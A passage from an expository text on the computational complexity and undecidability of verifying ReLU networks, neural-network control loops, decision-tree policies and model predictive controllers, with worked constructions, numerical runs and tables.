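When T is written in binary, the reduction uses Boolean formulas described by small circuits. Each circuit takes a number i and outputs the i-th clause of its formula, which can have exponentially many clauses and variables. The machine has a short program, but it reads an exponentially long assignment from its tape and checks the clauses one by one. The starting point therefore has exponentially many relevant digits, even though the network and both boxes have short descriptions. Exponential time is enough to guess such a point and follow its trajectory, so the problem is in NEXP.

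For the problem without a limit, Bournez and colleagues reduce from the halting problem for a machine M on an empty tape. The starting box is a single point that encodes M's initial configuration, and the point's trajectory reaches the target exactly when M halts.

### Which of these results need the flag

The undecidability proof works without the flag, because its only starting point and every later point are valid encodings. The three-unit simulation therefore suffices, so reachability without a time limit is already undecidable at width 3. A second version, which does need the flag, starts from the larger box and concerns whether M accepts any input.

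The flag makes a difference when time is limited and the starting point can vary. In the table, EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

| Time limit | One starting point, width 3 | Box of starting points, width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| unary | P-complete | NP-complete |
| binary | EXPTIME-complete | NEXP-complete |
| none | undecidable | undecidable |

With one starting point and a time limit, a computer only has to follow the trajectory. If the starting point can be anywhere in a box, the computer must also search for the right tape, and the invalid points must not produce false solutions. For the NP result, there are other ways to prevent false solutions.

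Bazille and colleagues did not use a flag in their NP-completeness proof for continuous maps of the plane. The second coordinate lists the choices for the subset-sum problem in base 5. Only the digits 1 and 4 are valid, but the other three also have harmless meanings.

| Digit | Effect on the sum | Effect on the rest of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | becomes 0 |
| 1 | none | unchanged |
| 2 | none | every digit d becomes 4 − d |
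| 3 | adds part of the number | becomes 0 |
| 4 | adds the number | unchanged |

The strange rule for digit 2 keeps the map continuous. The rest of the list has its largest value, 444…, at the upper end of the interval for digit 1, and is 000… at the lower end of the interval for digit 4. Between these points the map has to go from 444… to 000…, and replacing every d by 4 − d does this. A trajectory whose list becomes 0 misses the target, because the target requires a positive second coordinate. Any trajectory that reaches the target has added only whole numbers from the list, so it corresponds to an actual solution.

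This works because every list of takes and skips is a valid selection, including a flipped one, but flipping a Turing machine's tape mid-run would corrupt the computation. Bazille and colleagues left open the case where the time limit is written in binary. The width-4 theorem settles it for maps with enough coordinates. Three coordinates should suffice, since x₃ is only scratch space, but the case of continuous maps of the plane still appears to be open.

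*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) appeared a month before the width-4 simulation and gives another proof of the NP result. The problem is whether a network with one input x in [0, 1] can output 0 in a single pass. The n digits of x encode the truth values of the n variables in a Boolean formula with three literals per clause. Width 3 is enough if x is a valid encoding. The network cycles through the digits once per clause and records a digit 3 in a second stored number for each clause that the assignment violates.

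For arbitrary x in [0, 1], the network first tests whether x is one of the 2ⁿ codes with n digits. The test applies a function F n times. F equals 4x − 1 on [1/4, 1/2], 4x − 3 on [3/4, 1], and 1 elsewhere, except on two steep ramps of width ε that end at 1/4 and 3/4. The result is 0 at every n-digit code, such as 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16 for n = 2. Because F is continuous, the result is also 0 at some unwanted points, all within ε of a code with at most n digits. The network fills in any missing digits with 1s, so for small enough ε the clause check gives nearly the same result as for a valid assignment. A fourth unit carries the test result to the end, where the network adds it to the number of violated clauses.

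This test has to read the whole input before the main computation begins. This is feasible for n digits, but an input with exponentially many digits would require an exponentially deep network. The running flag checks each digit when the machine reaches it, so a network of polynomial size is enough. The result for binary time limits therefore depends on the flag more than the other two results do.

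The October construction also shows that, on valid encodings with n digits, counting the zeros of a width-3 network is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. This result does not carry over to all of [0, 1], because the network can treat several inputs as the same assignment.

### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth functions such as tanh instead of ReLU. Verifying them exactly leads to equations involving the exponential function, and whether an algorithm can always solve these depends on unproved conjectures. Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance δ > 0. The correct answer is "yes" if some point of the starting box lands within δ of the target, and "no" if every point stays more than 2δ away from it. In the remaining cases any answer is acceptable, which makes this a promise problem. They prove this problem NP-complete at width 6, both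 for a single pass and for T iterations with T in unary. The theorem covers tanh, sigmoid and most other common activation functions.

The two extra units come from imitating ReLU with another function ρ. A unit that only carries a number x can use a point α where ρ has a nonzero derivative, because

(ρ(α + hx) − ρ(α))/(h·ρ′(α))

is close to x for small h. For tanh with α = 0, h = 0.01 and x = 1, it is about 0.99997. Four such units carry the four coordinates, and two more compute an approximation of ReLU for the coordinate that changes.

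This reduction requires ReLU networks whose output misses the target by at least a fixed margin on every "no" instance. Bournez and colleagues take the margin from their width-4 construction, but the flag does not guarantee one, because err is arbitrarily small just outside the valid intervals. The network from *Fractal Gadgets* does have a margin, so it appears to meet the requirement. Its output is 0 for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 for every input if it is not.

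The theorem does not extend to longer times. If one iteration can multiply an error by L, then T iterations can multiply it by Lᵀ, so the approximation must be accurate to about T·log L digits. This number is polynomial if T is written in unary but exponential if T is written in binary, and it is open whether the problem is NEXP-hard in the binary case. Without a time limit, no fixed precision is enough, so this method does not prove undecidability for smooth networks.

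### Discretised neural ODEs

In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), the state changes continuously at a rate determined by a neural network. A computer simulates it in discrete steps. Bournez and colleagues state the same three results, NP-completeness, NEXP-completeness and undecidability, for discretised neural ODEs in dimension 5.

They use a correspondence between numerical solvers and networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a small factor α instead of replacing them with 0. A layer of such units with an invertible weight matrix matches one step of a solver that treats the linear part and the activation function in turn. If λ is the leaky function, then

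ReLU(z) = (λ(z) − αz)/(1 − α),

so one additional unit that carries z allows leaky units to imitate ReLU. This raises the width from 4 to 5.

The result concerns the numbers the solver produces with step size 1, which can differ considerably from the exact solution of the equation. The rate of change also depends on time and may switch at every whole number. It is an open question whether the exact solution of a piecewise-affine equation with a continuous rate of change can simulate a Turing machine.

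The proof also has a gap, because it does not explain how a network whose layers all have invertible matrices and leaky units could imitate the width-4 network. Such a network never maps two points to the same point, but the width-4 network does, for example when it overwrites x₃. The claim about dimension 5 is therefore less certain than the results about ReLU networks.

### What is still open

At width 1, a single pass is easy to verify because the network computes a monotone function with few pieces. At width 2, the complexity is unknown, even on valid encodings. In *Fractal Gadgets*, Bournez and colleagues conjecture that the problem is NP-hard. For arbitrary inputs in [0, 1], width 3 is also open, because no unit is left to carry the result of the validity test.

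Iterated networks of width 2 include every continuous piecewise-affine map of an interval to itself. An algorithm that decides reachability at width 2 would therefore decide it for all these one-dimensional maps, which is an open problem. No one has proved that a simulation with a validity flag needs four units, either.

These constructions do not work for non-expansive networks, which never increase the distance between two points, because reading a tape requires multiplying by 4 repeatedly. Bournez and colleagues believe that reachability with a time limit is easier for non-expansive networks, but have no proof. If every step multiplies all distances by at most a fixed factor below 1, however, all trajectories approach a single fixed point at a known rate. If this point lies in the interior of the target, every trajectory enters the target, and if it lies outside, only a limited number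 of steps needs checking. This argument does not settle the case where the fixed point lies exactly on the target's border.

The hardness results use networks whose weights encode the instruction table of a Turing machine, so we can infer little from them about networks whose weights are learned from data. Bournez and colleagues suggest measuring difficulty by the number of unstable units, which are active for some points of the starting box and inactive for others. If the written-out network has k unstable units, it has at most 2ᵏ activity patterns, and each gives a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. Verification is therefore feasible when k is small, however deep or wide the network is.

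## A ReLU controller that runs a counter program

A feedforward network that controls a machine has no memory between commands. But each command changes the machine's state, which the network reads before issuing the next command, so the loop iterates a map. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that no algorithm decides reachability for all such loops, even if the machine only stores the latest command. The proof simulates the two-counter machines of the first section, so every number in it is a whole number and a reader can follow a run by hand.

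### The loop and its reachability problem

The machine under control is the plant. Its state x consists of d numbers, which for a car with adaptive cruise control might be its speed and the distance to the car in front. The controller is a ReLU network N that computes a control input u from x, for example an acceleration. The plant is a function P that computes the next state from x and u. One turn of the loop is

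u = N(x), x′ = P(x, u),

and the closed loop is the single map C(x) = P(x, N(x)).

An instance of the reachability problem consists of N, P, a polyhedron X₀ of possible starting states and a polyhedron φ of target states. The question is whether Cᵗ(x₀) ∈ φ for some x₀ in X₀ and some number t.

Some complicated plants already make reachability undecidable without any controller. Schilling and Zimmermann therefore looked for a simple class of plants for which reachability might be decidable. The simplest candidate is P(x, u) = u, a plant that copies the control input into its state. The closed loop is then the network N itself, so decidability depends on what such networks can compute.

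### One gadget for each line of the program

A program has k lines, numbered from 0 to k − 1. The last line is STOP, and every other line contains one of three instructions.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| INC(i) | add 1 to counter cᵢ and go to the next line |
| DEC(i) | subtract 1 from cᵢ unless it is 0, and go to the next line |
| JZ(i, m) | go to line m if cᵢ = 0, otherwise to the next line |

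The state of the plant is (p, c₀, c₁), where the program counter p is the number of the current line. The counter-machine map in the first section is discontinuous at the borders between its regions. A ReLU network is continuous, but neighbouring configurations are one unit apart, so the network can change continuously from one formula to another between them.

The network first works out which line is active. For line ℓ, let r = ReLU(p − ℓ + 1) and

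aℓ = ReLU(r − 2·ReLU(r − 1)).

If p is a whole number below ℓ, then r = 0 and aℓ = 0. At p = ℓ, r = 1 and aℓ = 1. At p = ℓ + 1, the expression in the outer brackets is 2 − 2 = 0, and for larger p it is negative, so aℓ = 0 again.

Each line except STOP has its own gadget, a small group of units that carries out the instruction if aℓ = 1 and returns the state unchanged if aℓ = 0. The following formulas are for counter c₀, and those for c₁ are analogous.

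| Line ℓ | New p | New c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| INC(0) | p + aℓ | c₀ + aℓ |
| DEC(0) | p + aℓ | ReLU(c₀ − aℓ) |
| JZ(0, m) | p + aℓ + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(aℓ − c₀) | c₀ |

In the last row, ReLU(aℓ − c₀) equals 1 if line ℓ is active and c₀ is zero, and 0 otherwise. When it equals 1, the new p is ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1) = m, as the jump requires.

All k − 1 gadgets run in parallel, and the output layer adds their results. At most one gadget changes the state. While the program runs, the other k − 2 each return a copy of the old state, so the output layer also subtracts k − 2 copies of it. At the STOP line, all k − 1 gadgets return the old state, so one copy remains after the subtraction and the loop stays in that state.

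### A run with numbers

The following program empties counter c₀ and stops.

```
0: JZ(0, 3)
1: DEC(0)
2: JZ(1, 0)
3: STOP
```

Nothing changes c₁, so it stays at 0 and line 2 always jumps back to line 0. Suppose the run starts at (0, 2, 0). Line 0 is active, so a₀ = 1. Since c₀ is 2, ReLU(a₀ − c₀) = 0, and the gadget for line 0 returns (1, 2, 0). The other two gadgets return (0, 2, 0). The sum is (1, 6, 0), and subtracting two copies of the old state gives (1, 2, 0). The run takes seven steps in total.

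| State | Active line | Sum of the three gadgets | Sum minus twice the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | (1, 6, 0) | (1, 2, 0) |
| (1, 2, 0) | 1 | (4, 5, 0) | (2, 1, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0) | 2 | (4, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | (4, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| (2, 0, 0) | 2 | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |

In the third row the jump term is (0 − 2 − 1) × 1 = −3, which takes p from 2 + 1 back to 0. In the last row it is (3 − 0 − 1) × 1 = 2, which takes p from 0 + 1 to 3.

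In the theorem, every run starts at (0, 0, 0), because a program can first use INC instructions to set its counters. The target φ contains all states with p = k − 1. The loop reaches φ exactly when the program halts, and the halting problem for two-counter machines is undecidable.

### How small the controller can be

Reachability thus remains undecidable when the network has three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights, X₀ is a single point, and the target fixes the value of only one output. The number of units per layer grows with the program, unlike in the width-4 networks of the previous section. The single starting point matters because the construction has no validity flag to exclude runs from invalid states. For example, if X₀ contained a state with p = 0.5, then a₀ and a₁ would both be 0.5, and two gadgets would each carry out half an instruction.

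Schilling and Zimmermann also give a version with a single hidden layer, using the method that turned many layers into one matrix for saturated-linear systems. The six hidden layers and the output layer become seven parallel tracks, so seven turns of the new loop perform one turn of the old one. Between multiples of seven, a track with meaningless contents might produce a target state by accident. To prevent this, the construction adds seven coordinates that start as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The 1 moves one place at each turn, and a state can be a target only when the 1 is back in first place. In this version the dimension of the state grows with the program.

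In fact, one hidden layer and three dimensions are possible at the same time. Let

Λ(s) = ReLU(s + 1) − 2·ReLU(s) + ReLU(s − 1),

which is 1 at s = 0 and 0 at every other whole number. Then Λ(p − ℓ) can replace aℓ. The test for "line ℓ is active and cᵢ is zero" becomes

zℓ = Λ(p − k·cᵢ − ℓ).

If cᵢ is at least 1, then p − k·cᵢ is negative because p is less than k, so the argument of Λ is negative and zℓ = 0. If cᵢ = 0, then zℓ = Λ(p − ℓ). The new program counter is p plus all the aℓ, plus (m − ℓ − 1)·zℓ for each jump. An INC line adds aℓ to its counter, and a DEC line subtracts aℓ − zℓ. Each new value is a weighted sum of ReLUs of affine functions of the three inputs, so a network with one hidden layer can compute all of them. In the program above, k = 4, so the test for line 0 gives Λ(−8) = 0 at (0, 2, 0) and Λ(0) = 1 at (0, 0, 0).

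### An earlier recurrent network, and decision trees

Hyötyniemi (1996), in *Turing Machines are Recurrent Neural Networks*, had already encoded counter programs in ReLU networks, without a plant. His system is x → ReLU(Ax), with no constant terms. It has one unit for each variable, one for each program line and two more for each conditional jump. The current line's unit holds 1, and all other line units hold 0. An increment passes this 1 to the next line's unit and also adds it to a variable.

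A jump "if V is not zero, go to line j" takes two steps and uses two extra units. In the first step, one unit copies the token and the other computes ReLU(token − V), which is 1 only if V is zero. In the second step, line j receives the first unit's value minus the second's, and the next line receives the second unit's value, so exactly one of the two lines receives the token. Hyötyniemi's example copies a number from one variable to another. It has two variables, three lines and one jump, so the matrix is 7 × 7, and a run with input n takes 4n + 2 steps.

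The token replaces the constants that the selectors aℓ need, but the state has at least one coordinate for every program line. Schilling and Zimmermann store the program entirely in the controller's weights, so the state needs only three numbers. They say their encoding is mainly of pedagogical value.

A decision tree can replace the network. Each inner node compares one coordinate of the state with a constant, and each leaf contains a fixed command. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) uses the plant x′ = x + u, which adds the command to its state. The tree first finds the current line by comparing p with 1, 2, 3 and so on. For an increment, the leaf's command adds 1 to the counter and 1 to p. For a decrement or a jump, one more node tests whether the counter is at most 0. The tree can switch abruptly between commands,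 so it needs no ramps or selectors. Reachability is undecidable for these loops too, including in continuous time, where the plant moves at constant speed between commands.

With a time limit written in binary, the decision-tree problem is PSPACE-complete, whereas the corresponding problem for width-4 networks is NEXP-complete. One reason is that the plant in the decision-tree problem only adds numbers from a finite list, so its state has polynomially many digits even after exponentially many steps and can be stored in polynomial space. But a network that multiplies by 4 at each step can use exponentially many digits of the starting point. To prove PSPACE-hardness, Schilling and colleagues give each square of a bounded tape its own coordinate, and one command carries out one step of a Turing machine.

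### Real plants, bounded states and trained weights

In the theorem, the network carries out the whole computation and the plant just stores the result. For the question that Schilling and Zimmermann asked, this makes the theorem stronger, because the undecidability extends to any class of plants that includes this trivial one. Restricting attention to simple plants therefore doesn't make the problem decidable. The decision-tree version also addresses an engineer's possible objection that the plant computes nothing. In that version, the plant accumulates the counters and the controller only issues small corrections, much as a motor's position accumulates the effect of speed commands.

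A neural controller can do the same. If N simulates a program with the trivial plant, the controller N(x) − x simulates it with the plant x′ = x + u. More generally, take any plant x′ = Ax + Bu with rational matrices, at least three state coordinates and an invertible B. After padding N with coordinates that stay at zero, the controller

u = B⁻¹(N(x) − Ax)

makes the closed loop equal to N. So reachability is undecidable for each such plant on its own, with only the controller varying. An invertible B means that the controller can set every coordinate of the state independently in one step. Most machines don't allow this. A car's engine, for example, changes its speed directly but its position only through the speed. Neither theorem settles what happens for one particular plant of that kind.

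Another difference from physical systems is that the counters can grow without limit, whereas the speeds and positions of real machines are bounded. If line 1 of the example program were INC(0) instead of DEC(0), the run from (0, 2, 0) would never end and c₀ would exceed every bound. But the width-4 construction of Bournez and colleagues shows that bounding the state does not restore decidability if its coordinates can have unlimited precision.

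*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes another undecidable problem with a bounded state, for recurrent networks that read a letter at each step. The network's state lists the probabilities that a probabilistic automaton is in each of its states, so every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. A single layer of ReLU units updates these probabilities, and no algorithm can decide whether some sequence of letters brings the output to at least 1/2. The difficulty comes from the choice of inputs, which could represent outside events in a control loop, whereas Schilling and Zimmermann's loop receives no inputs.

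Limiting both range and precision makes reachability decidable, because a loop with finitely many states must eventually repeat one. But three 32-bit numbers allow 2⁹⁶ states, about 8 × 10²⁸, so waiting for a repeat is of little practical use.

The third objection is that someone chose the weights by hand, while real controllers learn theirs from data. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, trained controllers that run programs. At each step, a controller reads one cell of an unlimited grid of symbols, writes a symbol and moves on, so the grid serves as the plant and holds most of the memory. For the universal task, a hand-designed expert controller ran five Turing machines on inputs of at most five symbols. The training data included what the expert read, wrote and did next, but not its internal state.

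A controller with 4,335 parameters learned from 75 such traces to simulate these five machines and five others not in its training data, up to the test limit of 500 symbols. Papazov and colleagues then extracted finite-state controllers from trained models and proved that these simulate every Turing machine on inputs of any length. The proof for the neural controllers themselves needs additional assumptions, which the team tested empirically.

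So gradient descent can find weights that run arbitrary programs, at least when the training data show a universal machine running. This is weak evidence about a network that learned to steer a car, since nothing in its training rewards simulating counter machines. Some trained controllers are also easy to verify. Schilling and colleagues trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, distilled it into a decision tree with five nodes, and proved that the tree keeps the pole balanced forever from a set of starting states.

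### Plants that an automaton can describe

Although the problem is undecidable, a search can still find every unsafe loop. For a single starting state, it is enough to follow the trajectory. If the set X₀ contains infinitely many starting states, the search must handle them all at once. Schilling and Zimmermann give a method for doing this when a Büchi automaton can describe the plant.

A Büchi automaton has finitely many states and reads an infinite string of symbols. It accepts the string if some run visits an accepting state infinitely often. A real number can be written as such a string in binary, with a sign and a point. To check a relation between several numbers, the automaton reads one digit of each at the same time. For x + y = z, it reads from left to right and only has to record whether the next place must produce a carry. In 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.10, the first place after the point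 has the digits 0, 0 and 1, which is correct only if the second place produces a carry. The second place has the digits 1, 1 and 0, so it does.

Automata can also compare numbers and multiply them by rational constants, so they can do everything a ReLU network requires. Sälzer and colleagues had shown that for every ReLU network N, some Büchi automaton accepts exactly the pairs (x, N(x)). Schilling and Zimmermann call a plant ω-regular if such an automaton accepts exactly its input-output pairs. Joining the network's automaton to the plant's gives an automaton for one pass through the loop, and repeating the construction gives one for the pairs (x, Cᵗ(x)), for any fixed t.

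For t = 0, 1, 2, …, the procedure restricts this automaton to pairs with x in X₀ and Cᵗ(x) in φ, and tests whether it accepts any string. As Bollig notes, the test takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions, although the automaton can grow quickly with t. If some start leads to the target, the procedure detects this after finitely many rounds, so reachability is semi-decidable for ω-regular plants. Since the trivial plant is ω-regular, no algorithm can decide reachability for the whole class. The procedure is exact at every t. The closed-loop verifiers NNV and Verisig 2.0 instead use approximations whose errors accumulate, which limits them to finite time horizons, according to *Vancomycert* (2026).

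Multi-mode linear maps, which can model adaptive cruise control, are one class of ω-regular plants. Such a plant has finitely many modes, each with its own formula x′ = Ax + Bu + c, and the region that contains x′ and u determines the next mode. With a ReLU controller, the closed loop is a piecewise-affine map that may be discontinuous. For these plants the automata are convenient but not essential, because solving linear inequalities, as in the first section, also answers the question for each t.

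A plant that rounds its state down to a whole number has infinitely many pieces on the real line, but it is still ω-regular because an automaton can check that all digits after the point are zero. X₀ and φ can also be sets such as the natural numbers, which are not finite unions of polyhedra.

Plants that square a state variable are not ω-regular. Squaring gives multiplication, because 2xy = (x + y)² − x² − y². If automata could handle both whole numbers and multiplication, they could decide every statement about addition and multiplication of natural numbers, which is impossible. This excludes a car with air resistance, because air resistance grows with the square of the speed.

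Reachability is still semi-decidable, by a different method, for plants given by polynomials with rational coefficients. Alfred Tarski found an algorithm that decides the truth of any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison. For polyhedral X₀ and φ, "some start in X₀ reaches φ after t steps" is such a statement, so one can check each t in turn. If the plant's formula also contains the exponential function, checking even a single t runs into the same unsolved problem as for tanh networks.

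## Stability under a neural or predictive controller

A controller usually has to bring its plant back to a set point from wherever a disturbance has left it. With the set point at the origin, this means that the closed loop should be globally asymptotically stable. A linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where x⁺ is the next state, becomes a piecewise-affine map when a ReLU network computes u. It also becomes one under model predictive control, which finds each input by solving a small optimisation problem. Stability is undecidable for piecewise-affine maps in general, but that result alone does not establish that it is undecidable for these loops.

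### Which way the reduction has to run

No algorithm decides stability for every piecewise-affine map, but one may still decide it for every system in a smaller class. Linear maps x → Ax are piecewise affine with one piece, and their eigenvalues determine whether they are stable. Saturated-linear systems with a symmetric matrix also have an eigenvalue test. Stability could be decidable for loops with a particular kind of controller too.

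Löfberg therefore remarks that the step from predictive control to piecewise-affine maps "has the wrong direction" for transferring undecidability. The proof has to start from a class of systems already known to be hard and translate each one into a plant and controller whose closed loop is stable exactly when the original system is.

This is easy for ReLU controllers, because a ReLU network with suitable weights can compute any continuous piecewise-affine map. In predictive control, the designer chooses only the plant, cost and constraints. The feedback law must then arise as the solution of an optimisation problem whose predictions use the same plant that the law controls.

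### A linear plant with a ReLU controller

Korda (2021) proved in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks* that no algorithm can decide whether x⁺ = Ax + Bψ(x) is globally asymptotically stable, given rational matrices A and B and a ReLU network ψ with rational weights. The hard systems in the proof are the saturated-linear systems x → σ(Dx). Korda takes A = 0 and B = I, so the plant's next state is the controller's output. Two ReLU units replace each clipping unit, as in the first section, so the network has one hidden layer with two units for each coordinate of Dx.

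For example, let D be the 3 × 3 matrix from the discussion of saturated-linear systems, with rows (0, 2, −1), (1, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0). At x = (1, 0, 0), Dx = (0, 1, 2). Three hidden units add 1 and output (1, 2, 3), and the other three subtract 1 and output (0, 0, 1). The output layer subtracts the second triple from the first, then subtracts 1 from each coordinate, which gives (0, 1, 1). The next step returns the state to (1, 0, 0), so this controller does not stabilise its plant.

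In this construction, the number of states grows with the encoded Turing machine. With a deeper network, three states are enough, because the continuous three-dimensional maps with undecidable stability consist of affine functions and clipping, which ReLU layers can compute.

### Searching for a Lyapunov function

Korda's paper also contains a method for proving that a given loop is stable. It looks for a Lyapunov function, a continuous function V with

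V(x) ≥ 0 and V(x) − V(x⁺) ≥ |x|² for every state x.

Adding up the second inequality along a trajectory shows that the sum of all the |xₜ|² is at most V(x₀). The terms therefore tend to 0, so the trajectory converges to the origin. Korda shows that for ReLU networks, trajectories that start near the origin also stay near it.

A computer can search for V because y = ReLU(s) exactly when the polynomial conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y(y − s) = 0 hold. The search is for a polynomial V in the state and the outputs of the units such that V and V(x) − V(x⁺) − |x|² can each be written as a sum of squares plus terms that the conditions on the units make nonnegative or zero. Once the degrees of all the polynomials are fixed, this is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem with good solvers.

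A small case can be done by hand. Let the plant be x⁺ = x/2 + u with the one-unit controller u = −y, where y = ReLU(x). Then

(x⁺)² = x²/4 − xy + y² = x²/4 + y(y − x).

With V(x) = 4x²/3 this gives

V(x) − V(x⁺) − x² = −(4/3)·y(y − x).

The right side is zero whenever y is the unit's actual output, so V falls by x² at each step and the loop is stable. Readers can check this certificate by multiplying out the brackets.

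If the semidefinite program has no solution, the loop may be unstable, or it may be stable but need a V of higher degree. No algorithm can compute from the plant and the weights a degree that is high enough for every stable loop, because a search up to that degree would decide stability, which the undecidability theorem rules out. Some stable loops may have no such certificate of any degree. Korda proves that, on a closed and bounded set, a polynomial Lyapunov function exists if there is a twice continuously differentiable function W that is at least |x|² and falls by at least |x|² at each step.

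Korda tested the method on linear plants with random ReLU controllers, using only quadratic V. It certified every stable loop tested, up to the solver's rounding error. On a laptop, a loop with 10 states and one hidden layer of 500 units took 59 seconds, and one with 10 states and 30 layers of 20 units took 16 seconds. The largest plant had 50 states. These were proof-of-concept examples, and random weights are very unlikely to encode a Turing machine. Korda suggests that an average-case analysis might describe such problems better than the worst-case theorem.

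Restricting the search to a region around the origin needs care. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, give the example x⁺ = 2x, which is obviously unstable. For V(x) = (x² − 4)²/5,

V(x) − V(2x) = 4.8x² − 3x⁴,

which is at least x² whenever |x| ≤ 1/2. So V satisfies both conditions on this interval, but only because it has a peak at the origin and trajectories run downhill away from it. The global argument fails here because trajectories leave the interval where the inequality holds. A valid local proof also needs a level γ > V(0) such that all points with V(x) ≤ γ lie inside the region. Trajectories that start at these points can then never leave.

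The method needs activation functions that polynomial conditions can describe, which excludes tanh. In *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) designed substitutes for tanh and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) that these conditions can describe exactly. They also extended the method to a broad class of recurrent networks.

### Predictive control, and a square to complete

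At each time step, a model predictive controller measures the state x and uses a model of the plant to predict the effects of different input sequences over the next N steps, where N is the horizon. It chooses the sequence that minimizes an objective function while satisfying all the constraints, applies only the first input, and repeats the calculation at the next step. In linear predictive control, the plant is linear, the objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear inequalities. As long as the same constraints hold with equality at the optimum, the optimal input solves a system of linear equations and is an affine function of x. This function changes when that set of constraints changes, so the closed loop is piecewise affine.

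Löfberg's theorem says that no algorithm can decide global asymptotic stability for linear predictive control, even with a horizon of one step. The shortest proof uses the plant

x⁺ = 2Ax + u,

with as many inputs as states. The controller minimises

|x|² + |u|² + |x⁺|²,

subject to the condition that every coordinate of x⁺ lies in [−1, 1]. The term |x|² is the same for every choice of u, so we can ignore it. Choosing u amounts to choosing the next state z = x⁺, with u = z − 2Ax. The rest of the cost is then

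|z − 2Ax|² + |z|² = 2|z|² − 4z·Ax + 4|Ax|² = 2|z − Ax|² + 2|Ax|².

Only the first term on the right depends on z, so the best z is the point of the cube closest to Ax. The squared distance is a sum over coordinates, and each coordinate has its own limits, so each coordinate of Ax is clipped separately. Therefore

x⁺ = σ(Ax).

Every saturated-linear system is thus the closed loop of a predictive controller, and a program can compute that controller from A. Since stability is undecidable for saturated-linear systems, it is also undecidable for these closed loops. The plant has a factor of 2 because the equal weights on u and x⁺ make the controller move the state halfway from 2Ax to the origin.

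With one state and A = 3/2, the plant is x⁺ = 3x + u. The table follows the loop from x = 0.4.

| x | 3x (next state if u = 0) | 1.5x | Chosen u | x⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.35 | −1.7 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −2 | 1 |

The state gets stuck at 1, although the input u = −3x would take any state to 0 in a single step. At x = 1 this input has a cost of 9, while staying at 1 has a cost of 5, made up of 4 for the input and 1 for the next state. The controller has a horizon of one step, so its objective omits the further cost of 5 at every later step. With a horizon of two, the same cost and constraint give x⁺ = 6x/13 for every state in [−1, 1], and the loop is stable.

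The general question is easy for a single state, since x → σ(ax) is stable exactly when |a| < 1. It becomes difficult for large matrices.

### Input limits, soft limits and a fixed number of states

Most real controllers have limits on their inputs, such as the maximum opening of a valve. Löfberg covers this case with a plant whose state has two parts, z and y:

z⁺ = u, y⁺ = 3Az − u,

where every coordinate of u must lie in [−1, 1]. With v = Az, the part of the cost that depends on u is

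|u|² + |u|² + |3v − u|² = 3|u − v|² + 6|v|²,

so u = σ(Az) and z follows the saturated-linear system. Without y, the cheapest input would always be zero. The new value of y depends only on the old z and tends to 0 whenever z does, so adding it does not change the answer to the stability question.

Engineers often soften a limit by penalising violations instead of forbidding them, so that the optimisation problem always has a solution. In Löfberg's soft version, the controller may exceed the limit on each input by some s ≥ 0, with a penalty of 6s². The best input is halfway between v and σ(v). For v = 3 in one coordinate, it is u = 2, which exceeds the limit by 1. The plant z⁺ = −Az + 2u then gives z⁺ = −3 + 4 = 1, which equals σ(3).

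In all of these versions the number of states grows with A. Another construction has only three states and six inputs. It starts from the continuous maps φ of three-dimensional space whose stability is undecidable. Each coordinate of φ is a difference pᵢ − qᵢ of two convex piecewise-affine functions, each the maximum of finitely many affine functions. The plant is x⁺ = v − w, where the inputs v and w have three coordinates each and must satisfy v ≥ p(x) and w ≥ q(x), coordinate by coordinate. The constraint on each coordinate is a list of linear inequalities, one for every affine function in the maximum. If the controller always chooses the smallest allowed values of v and w, then x⁺ = p(x) − q(x) = φ(x).

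However, the smallest allowed values of v and w do not always minimise the objective. Take one dimension with φ(x) = −|x|, p = 0 and q = |x|. At x = 1 the controller must minimise v² + w² + (v − w)² subject to v ≥ 0 and w ≥ 1. The objective is 2 at the corner v = 0, w = 1, but only 1.5 at v = 1/2, w = 1, which would make the next state −1/2 instead of −1. Adding |x| to both p and q leaves their difference unchanged and moves the corner to v = 1, w = 2, where increasing v or w no longer lowers the objective. In general, the corner is optimal if p and q are both at least |φ| in every coordinate, and adding a large enough multiple of the largest |xⱼ| to both ensures this.

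| Constraint on | Plant | States | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| predicted state | x⁺ = 2Ax + u | n | n |
| input, hard | z⁺ = u, y⁺ = 3Az − u | 2n | n |
| input, soft | z⁺ = −Az + 2u, y⁺ = 4Az − u | 2n | n |
| state and input together | x⁺ = v − w | 3 | 6 |

In every version, the prediction horizon is one step, the weights on states and inputs are 1, and the optimisation problem has exactly one solution for every state. So the undecidability doesn't come from long predictions, ties between equally good inputs, or states with no allowed input. It also doesn't depend on an unbounded state space. If we allow only states in the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ in the first version, the loop's state never leaves the cube, and stability is still undecidable.

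### Few states and one input

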